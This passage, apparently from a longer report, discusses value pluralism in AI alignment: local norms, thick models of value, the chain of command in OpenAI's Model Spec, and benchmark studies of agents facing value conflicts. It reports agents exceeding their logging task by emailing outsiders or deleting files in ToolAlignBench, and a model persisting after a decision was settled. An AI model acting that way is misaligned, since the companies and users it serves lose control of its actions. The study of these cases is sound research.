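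The strongest objection to a system of local norms concerns people inside a community who reject its norms. The teenagers in a neighbourhood that favours searches did not choose to live there. Gabriel argues that widespread local support does not justify practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life, and that AI may need some constraints that apply everywhere. The system therefore needs a general rule about which local norms it allows. It also needs a rule about boundaries, because people from both neighbourhoods use the park. Separate local norms, like firewalls between city departments, stop working well when one case falls under two authorities.

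### Recording reasons as well as preferences

Other researchers trace the problem to treating values as preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want both AI systems and the institutions around them to follow what people value. They argue that a preference ranking cannot do this well because it records a choice without the reasons for it. Someone who scrolls through a feed for three hours may be enjoying contact with friends or may be unable to stop, and the record of the choice is the same either way. Written principles have a different fault, which is that they leave the meaning of a word such as "fairness" to the language model's interpretation.

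Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would distinguish values from habits and passing tastes and represent how values support one another. An assistant using such a model might infer that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. In the park case, it could record that the lawyer objects to each unjustified search as a wrong to the person searched, a reason that is missing from a list of her preferences for B over C and C over A. A developer would then know that better lighting might satisfy her and that a legal aid clinic would not.

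These advantages are still largely hypothetical, since Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Someone also has to decide what counts as a genuine value, and a developer could dismiss an inconvenient wish as a habit or an addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that people who try to clean up preferences already make such judgements without admitting it. That seems right, and it is a good reason to state the judgements openly. But even a perfect record of the commander's and the lawyer's reasons would only describe their conflict more accurately. If no reinterpretation removes the conflict, the system still needs a way to decide.

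### Returning hard choices to people

Ruth Chang argues that AI systems should identify hard choices and hand them back to people. On her account, the options in a hard choice are on a par, and people settle it by committing to one of them. A system that always picks the option with the higher score would never detect a hard choice. It would rate law 0.01 points better than music and leave Nora, who could not rank the two careers, with nothing to decide.

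This proposal suits Nora because the choice is hers and she has years to live with it. It is harder to apply when a system makes many decisions for other people. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to process 100,000 claims a day and the system refers only 1 per cent to officials as hard. At 15 minutes each, these 1,000 claims would take 250 hours a day, the work of more than 30 full-time officials. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects more generally that leaving each decision to human judgement does not scale.

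Human review can also become a formality, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Handing back a choice helps only if it goes to the right person, and that person has the time, information and authority to decide differently. For example, a system that returns the decision about searches to the commander in effect serves order, because he will choose as he always would have.

Chang could reasonably answer that an agency should then automate fewer decisions, and that may be right for hard choices with grave consequences. But the system also has to be able to tell which choices are hard. If a developer sets it to return options only when their scores are close, it will miss a conflict in which it calculates that a large gain in order outweighs a search the lawyer would never accept.

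### Does incommensurability rule out a fixed specification?

Spizzirri argues that no fixed specification of values, whether a reward function, a list of principles or a learned model of preferences, is enough to keep an advanced AI system aligned as its abilities and circumstances change. The argument relies partly on Isaiah Berlin's pluralism, which Spizzirri takes to rule out any complete ranking of human values. A developer can keep several objectives separate and rule out plans that do worse than another plan on all of them, but the system must eventually choose one of the remaining plans. Spizzirri sees a problem with each of the three ways it could choose. Applying a hidden weighting brings back the common measure of value that pluralism rejects, choosing arbitrarily gives up the claim to be aligned, and asking a person does not scale.

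The argument shows that no single score can represent every value conflict, but it does not rule out fixed specifications in general. Values without a common measure may still be comparable, and where they are not, a fixed specification can leave the options unranked. For example, the police chief's range of 10 to 50 searches for each assault prevented leaves some plans unranked. He could write down this range and a rule to choose any plan that no other plan ranks above, and never change either. The specification would be consistent even though it sets no single exchange rate between searches and assaults.

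On Raz's view, all of these plans are eligible, so choosing one does not betray the values in the specification, though Spizzirri would call the final choice arbitrary. If the same group might always lose, the specification can require the system to alternate between groups or draw lots. This does not answer the lawyer, who thinks some of the plans should never have been eligible. But she objects to the specification's content, and would gladly accept one that fixed her own view permanently.

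Spizzirri argues more persuasively that an AI system may change the world in ways that alter what a value means. For example, a developer might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. If the system later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean that its explanations are clear or that they are also accurate, and the original wording leaves open which the developer wanted. This problem arises for monists as much as for pluralists, because new technology can also raise unforeseen questions about what counts as pleasure or well-being. It is a good reason to revise specifications, but it has little to do with incommensurability.

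Spizzirri limits the claim to closed specifications, those that have stopped changing in response to what they govern, and accepts that they are often adequate for narrow, closely monitored tools. A system with an open specification still has to act on the current version. If it must decide tonight whether to recommend searches, a better version next month would not help. Someone also has to decide who may revise the specification and on what evidence. If it adapts to the people who use the system most, the commander's 300 officers will soon have far more influence on it than the lawyer's two investigators.

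### Who chooses the procedure?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of training on preferences implicitly defines a rule for making collective decisions. Each such rule favours some values over others. A Borda count favours broad acceptability, while a head-to-head vote gives a bare majority its way even if the minority detests the result. Handing the choice back to a person favours that person. The written rules that developers give their models also favour some values over others, since somebody has to decide what the rules say and which takes priority when they conflict.

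A vote on which procedure to use would itself need a procedure, and Gabriel acknowledges that this could lead to a regress. In practice someone ends the regress by choosing a procedure, and for a commercial chatbot that is usually the developer. The developer could at least show outsiders where the choice matters by applying several voting rules to the same comparisons and publishing the cases in which the winner changes. These would include the question about the park, where B wins under a Borda count and A wins under Copeland's rule. The city could then discuss whether it wanted a compromise or the majority's first choice, which is easier to debate than the settings of a reward model.

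People often accept a procedure whose result they dislike. The lawyer might accept a vote on how many lamps to install, or even on how long the police keep their records. She would not accept a vote on whether officers may search people they do not suspect, and would want the city to rule that out beforehand. The commander could fairly reply that excluding the option would settle their dispute without a vote.

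## How do present AI systems handle conflicts between values?

The civil liberties lawyer wanted the city to rule out searches without suspicion before anyone voted. AI developers also settle some conflicts in advance, in public documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude.

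### A fixed order of instructions

The Model Spec ranks conflicting instructions mainly by who gave them, a ranking OpenAI calls the *chain of command*. The October 2025 version gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who usually sets it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in its written rules | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or age group | Root rules |
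| Developer | The organisation that builds an application | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the application | Any higher level |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Anyone, even by implication |

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may give hints but not solutions. A student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, without weighing how much the student would learn against how much she wants the answer.

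This order ranks the people who give instructions rather than the values at stake. Suppose the city, as the developer, builds a planning tool on an OpenAI model, and the commander and the lawyer both use it. If the city bans searches without suspicion, the commander cannot override the ban. If the city requires such searches, the lawyer cannot override the requirement, which holds unless a root or system rule forbids them. If the city gives no instruction, the commander and the lawyer have equal authority as users, so when their messages contradict each other, the tool follows the later one.

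The root rules come closest to what the lawyer is asking for, because no instruction or benefit to the user can justify an exception. Most of them are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This is sensible when the model can decline to write something, but much less helpful if it controls a valve at a chemical plant and waiting would also hurt people.

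OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not train models to obey only the instructions it thinks are good for society, because it would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a good reason to leave many choices to users, but OpenAI still chose the root rules and the order of authority. One of its three stated goals for the Model Spec also serves its own interest in avoiding legal and reputational harm.

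### Conflicts left to judgement

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, it now centres on faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values often conflict, and says the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged.

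Some examples in the new version settle a conflict firmly. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user tells the model to get an airline to cancel a $150 fee by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

In other examples, the model leaves the decision to the user. In one, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop her ordering sweets on impulse, but later asks it to order a chocolate cake. The model should question the order once, then place it if she confirms. Her earlier wish conflicts with her present one, much like the wishes of Schelling's drinker.

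Sometimes the model can serve both values. For example, a user wants to invite friends to a birthday party for Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The model takes account of this by suggesting ramen and mini-golf, and protects Leo's privacy by leaving his sobriety out of the invitation.

OpenAI leaves more to judgement when a model acts on someone's behalf. For example, a model clearing out an inbox should weigh speed against the risk of deleting something the user wanted. OpenAI lists considerations, such as preferring reversible actions and keeping actions proportionate to the task, but gives no formula for combining them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the latest version of OpenAI's guidance moves control of side effects to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it.

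The older version also addresses a conflict between honesty and kindness. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should say that some people believe in her and some don't, since a child may be listening. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells its models to be polite but not to tell white lies that would go against the user's interests.

thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. A rule can settle a conflict that its writers foresaw. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's character, which could help in cases nobody foresaw but makes its decisions harder to predict. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI also expects to depend increasingly on dispositions, such as reasoning well about human values in context.

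### When a company's instructions conflict with public welfare

Suppose a drug company uses an AI agent to summarise and file its internal documents, and one document shows that the company is distributing expired medicine. The agent could record this in the log or email the regulator. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tests what models do in such cases, using 128 scenarios in 16 fields, including health care, finance and aviation. Half of the scenarios contain evidence of wrongdoing, while the other half have the same format but report ordinary business results.

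The researchers ran 12 models five times on each scenario, or 640 runs per model. The agent's task was to summarise the documents and write internal logs, but it also had tools for sending emails and for exporting, changing or deleting files. The researchers called a run misaligned if the agent emailed an outside body or used one of the tools that violated its task. The table gives the percentage of all runs that were misaligned for each of the eight models with their safety training intact.

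| Model | Emailed outsiders | Emailed people inside the company | Any misaligned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 14.4 | 8.3 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.4 | 51.7 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5 | 29.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 6.3 | 44.1 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.4 | 35.3 | 47.7 |

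The last column combines very different actions, such as emailing a regulator, which may protect the public, and deleting a report, which could protect only the wrongdoer. Qwen-Coder took misaligned actions in 52.5 per cent of the runs with wrongdoing and 42.2 per cent of those without it, so most of its misconduct probably had little to do with a conflict of values.

The emails to outsiders are a better measure of that conflict. Across all the models, they occurred in 13.0 per cent of the runs with wrongdoing and 2.8 per cent of those without. Gemma sent them in 43.4 per cent of the runs with wrongdoing.

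The instructions described the agent as a logging and auditing tool and let it decide when and how to use its tools. An agent that wrote to a regulator exceeded its task, but it did not disobey an order to keep quiet, although the documents were marked confidential. The experiment mainly shows what models do when their instructions leave room for initiative.

Keluskar and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training explains the very low rates for the two GPT-5 models. It teaches models to rank instructions by their source, as in the chain of command. It also uses a reward of the form

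r = h · s,

where h is a reply's helpfulness and s its safety. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety earns as much as one with the scores reversed, so the reward allows some trade between the two. A reply that scores zero for safety earns nothing, however helpful it is. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The researchers tested the effect of *abliteration*, which removes the direction in a model's internal activity linked to refusing requests. In the runs with wrongdoing, Gemma's rate of emailing outsiders fell from 43.4 to 6.9 per cent and Mistral's from 27.5 to 0.3 per cent. Llama's rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.4 per cent, and its rate of misaligned actions of all kinds rose from 61.6 to 86.3 per cent. In some models, then, the training that makes them refuse harmful requests also seems to make them report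 wrongdoing.

Whether a low reporting rate is good depends on who else is watching for wrongdoing. GPT-5-mini emailed somebody inside the company in only about 3 of its 640 runs, although Keluskar and colleagues think a company would expect its agent to alert an internal ethics committee. The agent may have recorded the wrongdoing in its log, but it had been told that staff would read the logs only when looking for information. A warning there could go unread and change nothing, much as the files on Dutch families did not change the benefits policy. Keluskar and colleagues want companies to be able to predict what their agents will do, but they do not argue that agents should always obey.

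### Newer models and the effect of wording

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in 2025 that language models cannot reliably detect and resolve conflicts between norms. None of the models in ToolAlignBench came out in 2026. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models, most of them more recent, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model acted as an agent in three dilemmas:

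- A chemical plant is leaking. The agent's instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill.
- A confused elderly customer has already refused an upgrade she thought too expensive. The agent's instructions are to recommend upgrades to customers whose plan does not suit them.
- A customer asks a financial company what it does with her data. The agent's instructions are to be helpful but to link to the privacy policy, and she plainly wants a direct answer.

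The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times. They counted neither choice as correct. They checked whether a model's choices stayed the same when only the wording changed, whether higher stakes consistently shifted its choices in one direction, and whether it usually gave the same answer to the same prompt. In another 1,000 runs per dilemma, they added information that made one option better for everyone and gave the agent permission to choose it.

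Rewording alone had large effects. At one level of severity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action in question in nearly every run with one wording and in almost none with another, a difference of 99 percentage points. GPT-5.4's largest difference was 97 points, and eight of the nine models had a largest difference of more than 50 points.

The choices were far from random, however. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, changing the stakes moved the choices in a consistent direction or hardly moved them. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost very little and in 2 per cent when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. The two most consistent models in the privacy dilemma favoured opposite values. Claude almost always answered the question, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's wish for restraint in 85 to 90 per cent of runs.

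The extra runs tested whether a model notices that a conflict no longer exists. In the privacy dilemma, GPT-5.4 chose the better option every time, while Claude chose it in about 72 per cent of runs. Claude sometimes insisted on giving details even after the legal team had warned that its documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online.

This evidence supports Millière's claim that models are not reliable. Their answers often change when the same conflict is reworded. But most models do respond to what is at stake in a conflict, and some recognise when somebody with authority has settled it.

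One of the tests is hard to square with value pluralism. For a model that takes an action in a proportion p of runs at every level of severity, Libert and colleagues measure *decisiveness* as

D = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

A model that chooses each option half the time gets a decisiveness score (D) of 0. Its overall score is then also 0, because the overall score is the geometric mean of D and the other three scores. But if neither option is better, tossing a fair coin can be a reasonable way to choose. The coin would give the same odds however someone phrased the case, so sensitivity to wording is a much clearer fault than indecisiveness.

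Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three scripted dilemmas are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and several models scored almost perfectly on the chemical leak. In a separate test of insider trading, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused to break the law at every randomness setting tested. These were older models in a different scenario, but the result suggests that models may behave more consistently when a clear prohibition applies than when two legitimate ends conflict.

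The effect of wording is also a reason to be cautious about developers' own tests. OpenAI reports that its models follow the Model Spec better than before, based on tests with a small number of representative examples for each rule. A model could pass these tests and still decide differently when a user describes the same situation in different words.

### Do models have exchange rates between values?

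*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) inferred stable exchange rates between different goods from models' choices. In the park example, a researcher could estimate the rate that the lawyer refuses to consider by asking a model many times whether it is better to prevent one assault or to avoid a certain number of searches. If the model chooses to prevent the assault when the alternative is avoiding 19 searches, but chooses to avoid the searches when there are 21, its rate is about 20 searches per assault.

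Critics have found that such choices vary with the wording. If a new wording moved the point at which a model switches from 20 searches to 5, the first figure would describe the model's response to one prompt, not a settled view about liberty and order. Libert and colleagues found large effects of wording in recent models, which strengthens this objection, although they did not measure exchange rates.

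The way researchers ask for a judgement also matters. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several models rate how strongly short texts expressed a value, from −10 to 10. Rewording the prompt changed a score by 3.6 points on average when the models gave scores directly, and by 2.3 points when the researchers calculated them from rankings of the texts. This gives some support to inferring values from comparisons, as *Utility Engineering* did, but 2.3 points is still a large change, and the models were judging other people's texts, not choosing between outcomes.

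Even with perfectly stable wording, a model forced to choose between options will pick one whether or not it ranks them, a problem that also affects studies of people. If it picks each option half the time, it may treat them as equally good or may have no ranking of them. The small-improvement argument suggests a test in which one option is made slightly better, so that the model clearly prefers the new version to the original. If the model still split its choices evenly between the improved option and the other one, equality would be a poor explanation for the first result. Random variation could hide the effect of a small change, so the test would need many runs and several wordings.

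An exchange rate that passed these tests would still be only a product of training, so a city would need its own reasons to adopt it.

### Fixed priorities, firewalls and judged cases

Parts of OpenAI's design resemble the strategies that Thacher and Rein describe in public bodies, although OpenAI does not make this comparison itself. The chain of command is closer to absolute priority than to a bias strategy. One side always prevails, as in a bias strategy, but the lower instruction still counts whenever the higher one leaves room for it. For example, the maths student can choose which problem to work on and ask for a simpler hint.

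OpenAI also has something like a firewall between helping users and protecting the public. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec forbids models to enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. But OpenAI separately runs automated monitoring for violations of its usage policies. After a human review, it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. The model can concentrate on the user's task because another part of the company watches for danger. Some wrongdoing may still go unreported. For example, a company that hides losses from its investors may not physically threaten anyone, so neither the model nor the monitoring might lead to a report.

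Giving different groups different rules is another way to partly keep conflicting values apart. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, on top of the rules for everyone. OpenAI writes both sets of rules, whereas Leibo and colleagues propose that communities should adapt AI systems to their own norms.

*VALUEFLOW* takes an approach closer to balancing. Kim and colleagues want to let users choose how strongly a model's answer expresses each of several values. The lawyer might ask for a high level of liberty and a low level of order. A text can express both values strongly, and the settings don't specify how much liberty to give up for more order. A patrol plan based on them would still need a rule for how many searches to allow.

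The Model Spec's use of examples comes closest to casuistry. Many of its principles come with a short request, a reply that follows the principle, and one that violates it. OpenAI compares the document to a constitution supplemented by case law, since written principles cannot anticipate every case. It reports that its staff can often reach a consensus once they describe a trade-off precisely enough. This resembles the experience of the ethics commission on which Toulmin served, but colleagues at one company probably start with more in common than the commissioners did.

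thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. A casuist would want some obvious examples as paradigm cases, but she would need harder ones too. The example of the airline fee establishes that a model may not invent a death to save 150 dollars. It gives less help with a user who wants the model to hide her address from a violent former partner by giving him a false one.

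Casuistry also requires the ability to tell which differences between cases matter, and the sensitivity to wording suggests that models often lack it. Two police officers may describe the same search in different words, so a department that used a model to compare new searches with past ones would first have to reword each report several ways and check that the model's judgement stayed the same.
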